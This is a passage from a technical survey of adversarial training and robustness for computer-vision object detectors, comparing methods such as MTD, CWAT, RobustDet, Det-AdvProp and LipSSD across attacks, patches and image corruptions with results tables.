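*Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (Chen, Kung and Chen, 2021) addresses two further imbalances. The first is that a single object can dominate the total loss. The classification loss for an object is −ln p, where p is the probability the detector gives to the correct class. This loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, so an attack can keep raising the total by lowering p for an object the detector already misclassifies, without affecting the others. The paper's method, CWAT, caps each loss at 6, which the classification loss reaches when p falls to about 0.25%.

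The second imbalance is between classes. In a photograph of ten people and a dog, an attack can raise the total loss a lot without affecting detection of the dog. CWAT averages the loss within each class before averaging over classes, which gives the dog as much weight as all the people together.

On COCO, where many images contain several classes, a detector trained with CWAT scored 14.2 under a classification attack, compared with 13.0 for the researchers' own version of MTD. On PASCAL VOC, whose images usually contain fewer classes, training without the class weighting worked slightly better. Protection still varied widely between classes, and under the class-weighted attack a CWAT-trained detector had an average precision of 43.5 for cars and 3.3 for cows.

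### Attacking the retrained detectors again

Li and colleagues (2023, revised 2025) tested these methods by attacking each retrained detector anew. The attacks ran for 20 steps of 2 brightness levels each and could change any pixel by at most 8 levels in total. The table shows AP50 for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC under the attack on the classification loss. "Plain" adversarial training attacks the total loss, without the refinements of MTD or CWAT.

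| Training | Clean | Attacked | Relative drop | Clean points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 99.9% | – |
| Plain adversarial | 58.5 | 19.0 | 67.5% | 21.9 |
| MTD | 60.0 | 18.2 | 69.7% | 20.4 |
| CWAT | 58.2 | 19.1 | 67.2% | 22.2 |
| Plain adversarial, with an adversarially trained backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 53.8% | 10.7 |

Every adversarially trained detector did worse than the original on clean images, so the gains under attack come from robustness rather than higher general accuracy. That robustness is incomplete, since even the best detector in the table loses more than half of its clean score under attack. Its score of 32.2 under attack is 60% below the original detector's clean score.

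In Li and colleagues' experiments, MTD and CWAT did no better than plain adversarial training, although Zhang and Wang had found a large advantage for MTD. The results may differ because Zhang and Wang trained from scratch, whereas Li and colleagues started from detectors that already worked well on clean images. The two losses may still conflict, but correcting for that made little difference in their experiments.

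The attack on the localisation loss lowered scores less. The detector with plain adversarial training scored 40.3, and the version with the better backbone scored 51.8. Worst-case scores could still be lower than these. Li and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks for classifiers, because it is slow on detectors and parts of it don't apply to them.

### A defence that worked only against large steps

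Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, tried to keep adversarial training from reducing accuracy on clean images. They took a detector trained with MTD, trained it for a few more steps on either clean or adversarial images, and then measured its loss on a different batch. For most images, training on one kind raised the loss on the other. They concluded that a detector needs partly different parameters for clean and adversarial images.

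The detector RobustDet has several sets of convolution filters. A small network, the discriminator, first estimates whether the image is adversarial, and its output determines how much weight each set of filters gets. RobustDet also learns to reconstruct the clean image from its features, which should make the features less sensitive to the attack. It seemed to score close to an ordinary SSD on clean images while reaching an AP50 of 41.5 under the classification attack.

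This score fell to 0.7 when Li and colleagues changed the attack's step size. An undefended SSD scored 1.3 under the same attack. The earlier tests had used steps as large as the pixel limit, and the discriminator recognised only large changes, so an attack with several small steps could get past it. This may also explain the good score on clean images. If the discriminator classifies an attacked image as clean, the detector presumably uses the filters for clean images, which are as vulnerable as those of an ordinary detector.

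*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still repeats the original result, describing RobustDet as scoring higher than MTD and CWAT on both clean and adversarial images.

### Starting from a robust backbone

The method in the last row of Li and colleagues' results starts from a backbone already adversarially trained as an ImageNet classifier. Earlier methods started from ordinary backbones and used adversarial images only when training on the much smaller detection datasets.

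The recipe also changes the optimiser and trains the backbone at a tenth of the usual learning rate. Changing only the backbone raised the clean score from 58.5 to 64.7 and the score under attack from 19.0 to 29.0, so most of the gain under attack comes from the backbone. Further training can undo most of this gain. With the new optimiser and the full learning rate, the scores were 54.2 and 21.2. Training for ten times as long without a robust backbone didn't make up the difference.

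Compared with plain adversarial training, the full recipe mainly made the detector more accurate, adding 11.2 points on clean images and 13.2 under attack. The gap between clean and attacked scores shrank only from 39.5 to 37.5 points, so most of the improvement in the relative drop comes from the higher clean score.

Li and colleagues suggest that the backbone matters so much because small disturbances grow as they pass through the layers. To test this, they adversarially trained only half of a classifier's layers. Accuracy under attack was 38.6% when they trained the first half this way and 9.9% when they trained the second.

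Results on COCO also suggest that the backbone matters. With a pixel limit of 4, Li and colleagues compared Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector FCOS, and DN-DETR, a version of DETR that trains faster.

| Detector | Ordinary training: clean / attacked | Ordinary backbone, then adversarial training | Robust backbone, then adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 |
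| FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 |

The three designs scored within 2.5 points of one another under attack. Replacing their ResNet-50 backbones with ConvNeXt-T, a newer network that is also more robust as a classifier, raised all three scores to about 32. The detectors still performed poorly on small objects, with a COCO-style AP under attack of between 5.3 and 6.4 when they used the ResNet-50 backbone.

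### Training on one attack and testing on another

Winter and colleagues compared different attacks as training material. They fine-tuned detectors on sets of attacked photographs prepared in advance, because making new ones at every step would hardly be practical with the attacks they chose. OSFD, one of these attacks, takes about 44 seconds per image, so remaking some 5,000 training images for each of 50 epochs would take about four months on one graphics card.

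The table shows AP50 for YOLOv3. The number after CAA and EBAD is the strength of the attack, and the last row is for a mixture of 75% OSFD and 25% EBAD 50 images.

| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA 30 | EBAD 10 | EBAD 50 | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 75.8 | 6.0 | 22.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| CAA 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 72.1 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD 10 | 75.4 | 38.1 | 70.1 | 39.3 | 36.9 | 66.2 |
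| EBAD 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 73.6 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 67.6 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| Mixture | 73.0 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

Part of each gain comes simply from fine-tuning on PASCAL VOC photographs, as the control with unaltered images showed, but the differences between the fine-tuned detectors are still informative.

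Training on a weak attack gave little protection against a strong one. The detector fine-tuned on EBAD 10 scored 70.1 against that attack but only 39.3 against EBAD 50. The detector fine-tuned on EBAD 50 scored 70.0 against EBAD 10 and 66.0 against EBAD 50. We would expect this from the training objective, because every change of up to 10 brightness levels is also within a limit of 50. A detector that withstands the worst change within the larger limit therefore also withstands the smaller ones, but not the other way round. The stronger training lowered the score on clean images by 7.1 points, compared with 0.4 for the weaker.

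However, an attack's usefulness for training depends on more than its pixel limit. OSFD changes each pixel by at most 7 levels, yet the detector fine-tuned on it scored 65.2 against EBAD 30, compared with 51.8 for the detector fine-tuned on EBAD 10. OSFD may prepare a detector more broadly than an attack that only aims to mislabel objects, because it causes several kinds of error. Training on PhantomSponges protected the detector against that attack's single pattern, but gave much weaker protection against OSFD and the stronger mislabelling attacks.

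Training on OSFD images left one clear weakness, against EBAD 50. Replacing a quarter of those images with EBAD 50 images raised the score against EBAD 50 from 53.5 to 64.8, while the scores on clean images and against OSFD fell by half a point or less. Each photograph appeared only once in the mixture, so extra training images can't explain the gain. For Faster R-CNN, the same change raised the score against EBAD 50 from 51.5 to 62.1 and lowered the score against OSFD from 67.4 to 65.8. Winter and colleagues conclude that training on a mixture makes detectors more robust than training on any single attack. This is true of the overall balance, but training on EBAD 50 alone still protected slightly better against EBAD 50.

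They also recommend altering the whole training set, because adding clean photographs recovered little clean accuracy and often reduced robustness a lot. With CAA 30, for example, reducing the share of attacked images from 100% to 25% lowered the score against OSFD from 53.0 to 23.0. The case is weaker for training with OSFD, where attacking only 25% of the images gave a score of 64.1 against that attack, compared with 69.1 for the full set.

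The paper doesn't state whether the researchers made new test images against the fine-tuned detectors. Some results suggest that they reused the old images or that the attacks were weak. The detector fine-tuned on the mixture scored 73.0 on clean photographs but 73.7 under the weaker version of CAA. Its relative drop under the attacks in the table is at most 11%, compared with 54% for the best Faster R-CNN in Li and colleagues' table, which faced new attacks. The smaller drop is not good evidence that the mixture is the better defence. The paper's comparison shows which training images help against attacks prepared in advance, and the ranking could change if the attacker adapts to the new detector.

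### Limiting the network's sensitivity

Adversarial training depends on the attack that the developer chooses for it. Lébé and colleagues instead build a limit on sensitivity into the detector. If g is the network and K a fixed number, the network is K-Lipschitz when

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ K × ‖δ‖

for every image x and every change δ. The double bars stand for total size, the square root of the sum of squares. With K = 1, the output can never change by more than the input did. The limits of successive layers multiply, so two layers with limits of 2 and 3 can together enlarge a change up to six times.

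LipSSD, a version of SSD, limits the Lipschitz constant of almost every layer to 1. Its convolutions preserve the size of their input as far as possible, because layers that shrink their input would also weaken the gradients the network needs to learn. One pooling layer has a limit of 3, and the part that draws the boxes has no limit, so LipSSD has no mathematical guarantee for its detections. A looser version, SLipSSD, rescales the layers' outputs to improve clean accuracy, but is more sensitive to changes in its input.

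LipSSD was not trained on adversarial images, but on PASCAL VOC it scored between 16.6 and 52.0 under six attacks, with a limit of 3 on the total change to the image. The ordinary SSD scored 2.6 or less. On clean images, LipSSD scored only 56.6, compared with 78.7 for the ordinary SSD, a loss as large as that from plain adversarial training in Li and colleagues' tests. SLipSSD scored 65.1 on clean images but was more vulnerable than LipSSD to every attack.

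Lébé and colleagues then combined SLipSSD with MTD and raised the attack budget to 5. MTD trained the detectors on only the first two of the six attacks in the table.

| Test images | SSD with MTD | SLipSSD alone | SLipSSD with MTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 64.1 | 65.1 | 61.2 |
| Classification attack | 16.8 | 2.7 | 13.2 |
| Localisation attack | 33.3 | 7.2 | 31.9 |
| DAG | 15.1 | 0.7 | 20.3 |
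| Fabrication attack | 32.6 | 8.3 | 36.2 |
| Vanishing attack | 33.1 | 7.3 | 34.7 |
| Mislabelling attack | 38.4 | 13.6 | 53.7 |

The combination did slightly worse on the attacks used in training and better on all four new ones, where the average improvement was 6.4 points. The paper's figure of up to 15 points comes from the mislabelling attack alone. The constraint alone gave much less protection than MTD at this budget.

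Smaller training choices can affect the results as much as the defence does. A version of MTD closer to the original, which used batch normalisation (layers that rescale features using averages over a batch), scored 46.6 on clean images and 7.5 under the classification attack. The version without these layers scored 64.1 and 16.8, though the two may also have used different optimisers.

On the driving images of KITTI, the constraint lowered scores on clean images much less. SLipSSD scored 80.0 on clean images and 53.8 under the classification attack, compared with 79.8 and 22.9 for SSD. LipSSD lost 3 points on clean images but scored 65.3 under attack. However, the attack was much weaker than on PASCAL VOC. Its budget was 1 instead of 3 and was spread over a larger image, so the root-mean-square change could be only about 0.14 brightness levels, compared with 1.5. On a dataset of airport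 runways, with the same budget and image size, LipSSD's score fell from 94.8 to 22.4 under attack.

Training takes about twice as long as it does for an ordinary SSD, and developers can't start from ordinary pretrained weights. The method also doesn't yet extend to transformer detectors, because researchers have not settled how to limit the sensitivity of attention.

### Patches and newer detectors

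In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) trained a more recent detector, YOLOv10, against patches that hide people from it. In each of five rounds, they made a patch against the current version of the detector, then retrained the detector with that patch. During retraining, each person in the COCO images had a 25% chance of carrying a patch.

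This training hardly affected clean accuracy, and the COCO-style AP for people stayed at 58 or 59. The researchers compared each adversarial patch with plain grey ones to separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering part of a person. The grey patches lowered AP to about 52. In the simplest version of the experiment, with one new patch per round, the adversarial patches lowered it by another 10 points on average and by up to 16. The retrained detectors were more robust than the original to the first patch, but patches from later rounds did more harm on average.

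Detectors retrained on only the latest patches, even with three per round, partly lost their protection against the previous round's patches. Keeping all earlier patches in the training set prevented this loss. Bayer and colleagues still conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough against an attacker who keeps making new patches.

Adversarial training with a small limit on pixel changes also prepares detectors poorly for patches. *PBCAT* (2025) presents a method that includes patches in the training. FCOS trained this way had an AP50 of 58.0 on photographs of people with an adversarial patch, 28.1 points higher than with the usual limit on pixel changes. The method also made DN-DETR considerably more robust.

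The patches used in training have to resemble those in the attack. *AdROD* (2026) tested two adversarially trained detectors on stop signs attacked with semi-transparent patterns. Both had been trained on solid patches, one with patches on stop signs and the other with patches on people. The detector trained on people did noticeably worse.

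## Whether robustness gained against one kind of change carries over to another

A developer can rarely predict which kind of altered image a detector will meet, so it would help if training against one kind of change also worked against others. It sometimes does. For example, detectors trained on weak adversarial images cope better with corruptions, especially noise. There is much less evidence on whether training on corruptions helps against adversarial attacks, but tests on classifiers suggest that it gives almost no protection.

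### Results for each combination

The table gives the best detector result for each combination of training and test images, with the score before and after retraining. The scores come from different datasets and versions of mAP, so only the two scores within a cell can be compared.

| Training images | Tested on natural transformations | Tested on corruptions | Tested on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
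| Natural transformations | DETR on real dark photographs: 51.9 → 76.5 (weak evidence) | EfficientDet-D4 with AutoAugment: 30.1 → 31.5 (moderate) | YOLOv3: 28.7 → 46.2 (weak, stored attack) |
| Corruptions or stylized images | no test found | Faster R-CNN with stylized copies: 12.2 → 17.2 (strong) | no test found |
| Adversarial examples | no test found | EfficientDet-D4 with Det-AdvProp: 30.1 → 32.8 (fairly strong) | Faster R-CNN under a new attack: 0.1 → 32.2 (strong) |

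The strong results come from Michaelis and colleagues, who used stylized images, and from Li and colleagues, who attacked their retrained detectors again. The result for dark photographs, from Premakumara and colleagues, is weak because they had no comparison detector retrained for equally long on undarkened images. The YOLOv3 result comes from a person-detection study by Pavlitskaya and colleagues, who made their adversarial test images in advance.

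Both EfficientDet results come from *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, which tested six sizes of this family of one-stage detectors, from D0 to D5. AutoAugment is a set of image changes, including rotations and shifts inside an object's box, that an automated search selected for training RetinaNet. It raised D4's score on clean images by only 0.2 points, so better general accuracy doesn't explain its 1.4-point gain on COCO-C. The other five sizes gained 0.4 to 1.2 points on COCO-C.

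### Training on weak adversarial images

Adversarial training usually makes a detector less accurate on clean images. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* presents Det-AdvProp, a method that tries to avoid this by making very small changes and keeping clean and adversarial images partly separate. Det-AdvProp adapts AdvProp, an earlier method for classifiers.

Like Zhang and Wang's MTD, Det-AdvProp attacks the classification and localisation losses separately and keeps the version of each image with the higher total loss. It makes each version with a single FGSM step. With x for the clean image and x̂ for the chosen version, training looks for

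min over θ of the average, over training images, of [ L(x, θ, y) + L(x̂, θ, y) ]

The detector learns from every clean image and its adversarial copy. In most of the experiments, no pixel changes by more than one brightness level out of 255.

The network also keeps separate batch normalisation statistics for clean and adversarial images. If a feature averages 2.0 over clean images and 2.6 over adversarial ones, for example, a shared average of 2.3 would match neither. The developer discards the adversarial statistics after training, so the detector is the same size and speed as an ordinary one.

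With this method, EfficientDet-D4's score rose from 49.3 to 49.8 on clean COCO images and from 30.1 to 32.8 on COCO-C. The gap shrank from 19.2 to 17.0 points, so most of the gain on corrupted images reflects greater robustness rather than better detection overall. All six model sizes improved on COCO-C, by 0.8 to 2.7 points. The improvement appeared under all 15 corruptions and was largest for noise, at 4.36 points for Gaussian noise and 4.08 for shot noise. It also tended to be larger when the corruption was more severe.

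The paper's most complete comparison is for the slightly smaller D3.

| Training of EfficientDet-D3 | Clean mAP | mAP on COCO-C | Point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.8 | 28.8 | 18.0 |
| Ordinary, three times as long | 47.0 | 28.8 | 18.2 |
| AutoAugment | 47.0 | 29.6 | 17.4 |
| RandAugment (randomly chosen changes) | 47.0 | 29.7 | 17.3 |
| MTD with the same small pixel limit | 45.3 | 29.9 | 15.4 |
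| Det-AdvProp | 47.6 | 30.8 | 16.8 |

Extra computation can't explain Det-AdvProp's gain on COCO-C. The method takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training, but tripling ordinary training didn't improve the COCO-C score. New scenes can't explain the gain either, because the adversarial images are altered copies of the training images. MTD has the smallest gap between clean and corrupted scores and the highest rPC, at 66%, but only because its clean score fell. Det-AdvProp scored higher than MTD on both clean and corrupted images.

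Choosing the stronger of the two adversarial versions seems to matter little. When the researchers attacked the total loss instead, D4 scored 32.7 on COCO-C, compared with 32.8 for the full method. It scored 32.6 when they attacked only the classification loss and 31.7 when they attacked only the localisation loss. The difference was slightly larger for D3, which scored 30.8 with the full method and 30.4 with attacks on the total loss.

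Natural and adversarial training images also worked well together. D4 scored 33.9 on COCO-C when the researchers trained it further with AutoAugment after Det-AdvProp, compared with 31.5 and 32.8 for the two methods alone. However, the combined version had an extra round of training.

The Det-AdvProp study didn't test any detector under attack, so it doesn't show resistance to strong attacks. Its training images were changed by one brightness level in a single step, which is much weaker than the 20-step attacks with a limit of 8 levels that Li and colleagues used. The finished detector also runs on the clean-image statistics, which Det-AdvProp never uses when it makes or trains on adversarial images. An attacker would therefore target a version of the network that had no adversarial training in quite that form.

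### Why robust pre-training faded in one study and helped in another

The Det-AdvProp researchers first tried an easier approach, building detectors on backbones that others had already made more robust as classifiers. One of these backbones, trained with AdvProp, had a corruption error 6.1 points lower than an ordinary backbone's on ImageNet-C. But after up to 300 epochs of ordinary training on COCO, detectors with such backbones did about as well as the ordinary version, and sometimes worse, on both clean and corrupted images. The researchers therefore altered the images used to train the detector itself. Li and colleagues, however, found that most of their gain in robustness to attacks came from an adversarially trained backbone.

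These studies measured different kinds of robustness. An ordinary detector keeps more than half of its score on COCO-C but almost none under a direct attack, so a robust backbone can raise the score much more under attack. Li and colleagues also used a backbone trained against stronger attacks than those used in AdvProp.

The later training differed too. In the Det-AdvProp study, the detectors with robust backbones were then trained on clean images, so nothing in that training favoured keeping features that help only on altered images. Li and colleagues continued with adversarial images and updated the backbone slowly. Their tests of different learning rates, all with the same optimiser, show how much the slow updates matter. The scores are AP50 for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC.

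| Starting backbone | Backbone's learning rate | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0 (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| Robust | 1% of the usual rate | 67.5 | 30.8 |
| Robust | 10% | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| Robust | 20% | 63.4 | 28.5 |
| Robust | 100% | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Ordinary | 100% | 54.2 | 20.0 |

Retraining at the full learning rate erased nearly all of the robust backbone's advantage. Under attack, it was only 1.2 points better than an ordinary backbone, even though the retraining was adversarial. With an older optimiser, however, it stayed 10 points ahead at the full rate, so the learning rate alone doesn't determine how much of the advantage remains.

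Michaelis and colleagues found that stylized backbones also helped only a little after further training on ordinary photographs. Testing Li and colleagues' detectors on COCO-C would show whether the kind of test or the kind of further training matters more.

### Do all kinds of robustness rise together?

Pavlitskaya and colleagues conclude that retraining improved robustness to natural mutations, corruptions and adversarial examples at the same time, whichever failing images they used. If this held generally, a developer could train on the kind of altered image that is easiest to produce and also gain robustness to the other kinds.

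As discussed earlier, these results are more consistent with a detector that simply became more accurate. Models retrained on natural failures also scored almost the same on every test as those retrained on adversarial ones. In other studies, the kind of training image makes a clear difference, so the similar scores here suggest a common cause, such as the added scenes or longer training.

Kotyan and Vargas report another broad improvement, from a method that uses adversarial images and trains the network to produce similar features for an image and its adversarial copy. On BDD100K, Faster R-CNN's average score over 19 corruptions rose from 31.1 to 36.7. But its score on clean images also rose, from 43.0 to 47.9, so the gap between its clean and corrupted scores narrowed by only 0.7 points.

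The effect also varied by corruption. The score rose 7.9 points under Gaussian noise and 14.0 under reduced contrast, but fell 6.1 in fog and 10.1 in snow. Kotyan and Vargas suggest that fog and snow differ most from the adversarial changes used in training and can hide small objects completely. They also aim for robustness to attacks, but they report results only for clean and corrupted images.

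### An average that hid gains and losses

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) studied the same question earlier with image classifiers. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, they concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They trained classifiers on five broad groups of animals from ImageNet and tested them on ten common changes, including noise, blur and rotation. Their robustness score is calculated like rPC, but with accuracy instead of mAP.

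Averaged over the ten changes, the ordinary classifier scored 0.85 and four adversarially trained classifiers scored 0.84 or 0.85. But scores on individual changes differed widely, as the results for training against PGD show.

| Change to the test image | Ordinary training | Adversarial training (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Lower contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
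| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Shift | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Average of all ten | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Adversarial training made the classifier much more robust to noise and blur but less robust to changes in contrast, brightness and position. These effects cancelled out in the average, so "independent" is a misleading description. The training would help a developer who expects noisy images but not one who expects low contrast.

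Training on common changes gave almost no protection against adversarial images. Training a classifier on all ten common changes raised its average score on them from 0.85 to 0.97, but it scored only 0.01 under a direct PGD attack, compared with 0.00 for the ordinary classifier. Both classifiers scored 0.73 on PGD images made using another network. This is the closest evidence for how a detector trained on corruptions might perform under attack, though detectors could behave differently.

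### Image frequencies as an explanation

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation for these opposite effects in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Mathematically, any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image, like the shading of a sky, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next, like grain or a sharp edge. Fog and contrast changes affect mainly low frequencies. Noise has a much larger share of high frequencies than ordinary photographs do, and blur removes high frequencies.

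In the earlier example of a dark car against a pale wall, impulse noise added sudden jumps in brightness between neighbouring pixels. A network that responds less to such jumps is less likely to register them as edges. But it then relies more on broad differences in brightness, such as the one between the car and the wall, and fog weakens these differences.

Yin and colleagues tested the idea by adding one wave pattern at a time to small photographs and recording classifiers' errors. The ordinary classifier made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Training on Gaussian noise or adversarial examples greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest. When the added noise contained only very low frequencies, the ordinary classifier made fewer than half as many errors as either of the other two.

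They also filtered high frequencies out of the images before a classifier processed them. Like adversarial training, this improved accuracy under noise and blur but lowered it under fog and contrast changes. In earlier research they cite, adversarial training reduced accuracy under the strongest contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%.

However, frequency alone doesn't determine whether robustness carries over. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, and its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* attributes the drop to the noise destroying the normal statistics of photographs, in which low frequencies dominate.

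The detector results only partly fit the frequency explanation. Det-AdvProp helped most under noise, as expected, but it also helped somewhat under fog and contrast changes. Kotyan and Vargas's detector got worse in fog but improved most under contrast changes, where the explanation predicts a loss.

### How strong the adversarial training should be

Researchers have disagreed about whether adversarial training helps with corruptions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that standard adversarial training could greatly reduce robustness on ImageNet-C, especially to fog and contrast changes. This contradicted two earlier studies that had reported improvements on datasets of smaller images.

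Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, traced much of the disagreement to the size of the adversarial changes. Earlier studies had often used ready-made classifiers trained to withstand attacks, without adjusting this size. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, ordinary training gave 74.6% accuracy on corrupted images. Adversarial training with a limit of one brightness level raised this to 82.7%, but the usual limit of eight levels gave 73.8%. Larger changes lower accuracy on clean images, and beyond some point this loss outweighs the added robustness. The limit that works best against corruptions therefore differs from the one that works best against attacks.

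The benefit almost disappeared on larger images. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, accuracy on corrupted images rose only from 47.5% to 47.7%, or to 48.4% when the limit applied to the total change instead of the change to each pixel. Even on CIFAR-10, every method compared reduced accuracy under fog and contrast changes.

Kireev and colleagues also compared adversarial training with random Gaussian noise. A classifier trained only on images with noise of one strength did worse on both cleaner and noisier images. Adding stronger noise to only half the images reduced this problem and raised accuracy on corrupted images from 80.5% to 85.0%. This beat the best adversarial result of 83.4%, but the test included Gaussian noise, the same kind used in training.

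Most of the Det-AdvProp experiments used a pixel limit of one level, the same limit that worked well here. But MTD with that limit lowered D3's clean score by 1.5 points, so a small limit alone wasn't enough to prevent a drop for that detector. Det-AdvProp also uses clean images and separate statistics, and either could account for the difference.

### Training on a wider mix of changes

If training on a single kind of image shifts a network towards some frequencies at the expense of others, a broader mix might avoid the trade-off. Yin and colleagues found that AutoAugment improved a classifier on nearly all corruptions. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) also describes mixing varied changes, the approach used in AugMix, as effective for improving overall robustness. But it says researchers still needed a way to target one kind of change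 without losing robustness to the rest.

Training on a wide mix of image changes can also protect against an adversary limited to ordinary ones. Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, in *Beyond Lp Norms*, tested classifiers on 24 changes, including rotation, blur, noise and fog. Their attack tries 50 random settings of a change, such as 50 angles of rotation, and keeps the most harmful one. It lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet classifier from 68.4% on clean images to an average of 21.4%.

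The researchers then trained a classifier with one randomly chosen change per image, without searching for harmful settings. Its average accuracy under the attack rose to 50.0%, with no loss on clean images. Part of this gain came from a weak baseline, since the ordinary classifier had trained without the usual flips and crops.

Training a classifier against one change gave it some protection against others, both similar and dissimilar, but left it vulnerable to many of them. This doesn't conflict with Laugros and colleagues' finding that training on common changes gave almost no protection against PGD, because an attacker who can choose only an angle or the density of fog has far fewer options than one using PGD, who can adjust every pixel.

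### Patches combined with noise

Real images can have several problems at once, such as an adversarial patch photographed in poor light, which adds noise. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) tested patches combined with noise on detectors that hadn't trained on either. The patches came from earlier research on fooling three image classifiers, so none was made for the detectors in the table. The scores are mAP on COCO images.

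| Detector | Clean | Patch | Patch and noise | Relative drop, patch | Relative drop, patch and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 36.9 | 33.6 | 20.9 | 8.8% | 43.4% |
| YOLOv8 | 36.7 | 33.4 | 15.9 | 8.9% | 56.7% |
| YOLOv9 | 51.9 | 47.5 | 34.7 | 8.4% | 33.1% |
| YOLOv10 | 38.2 | 35.2 | 19.4 | 7.9% | 49.4% |
| YOLOv11 | 45.7 | 41.5 | 25.5 | 9.1% | 44.1% |

The patch alone lowered the score only slightly, while combining it with noise removed between a third and more than half of the score. Kumar and Agarwal conclude that testing patches without noise understates the danger. But they don't report detector scores for noise alone, so the noise might account for nearly all of the additional loss.

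If the patch and the noise act independently, the shares of the score that remain should multiply:

share kept with both = share kept with the patch × share kept with noise

Faster R-CNN kept 91.2% of its score with the patch alone and 56.6% with the patch and noise together. If noise alone left 62.1% of the score, multiplying the two separate effects would give the combined result. That figure is plausible, since Faster R-CNN keeps only about half of its score on average on COCO-C. The patch would do more damage in noise only if noise alone left more than 62.1%.

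The classifier results suggest more strongly that noise makes the patches themselves more effective. The attack succeeded on 7.0% of images for a ResNet-50 classifier with a patch alone, and on 27.7% with Gaussian noise added. This rate apparently counts only images that the classifier assigned to the attacker's chosen class, not all errors, because AlexNet classified only 8.4% of patched images correctly while the attack's success rate was 26.3%. Noise alone probably wouldn't produce one particular wrong class that often, but a test with noise and no patch would be needed to confirm this.

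Kumar and Agarwal also trained separate classifiers, using no noisy images, to flag images that contain a patch. On COCO, with patches seen in training, one classifier was 97.8% accurate on images without added noise and 95.9% accurate on noisy ones. With unseen patches, the best classifier reached only about 80% without noise and lost 5 to 6 points with it. New patch designs therefore reduced these classifiers' accuracy more than noise did.
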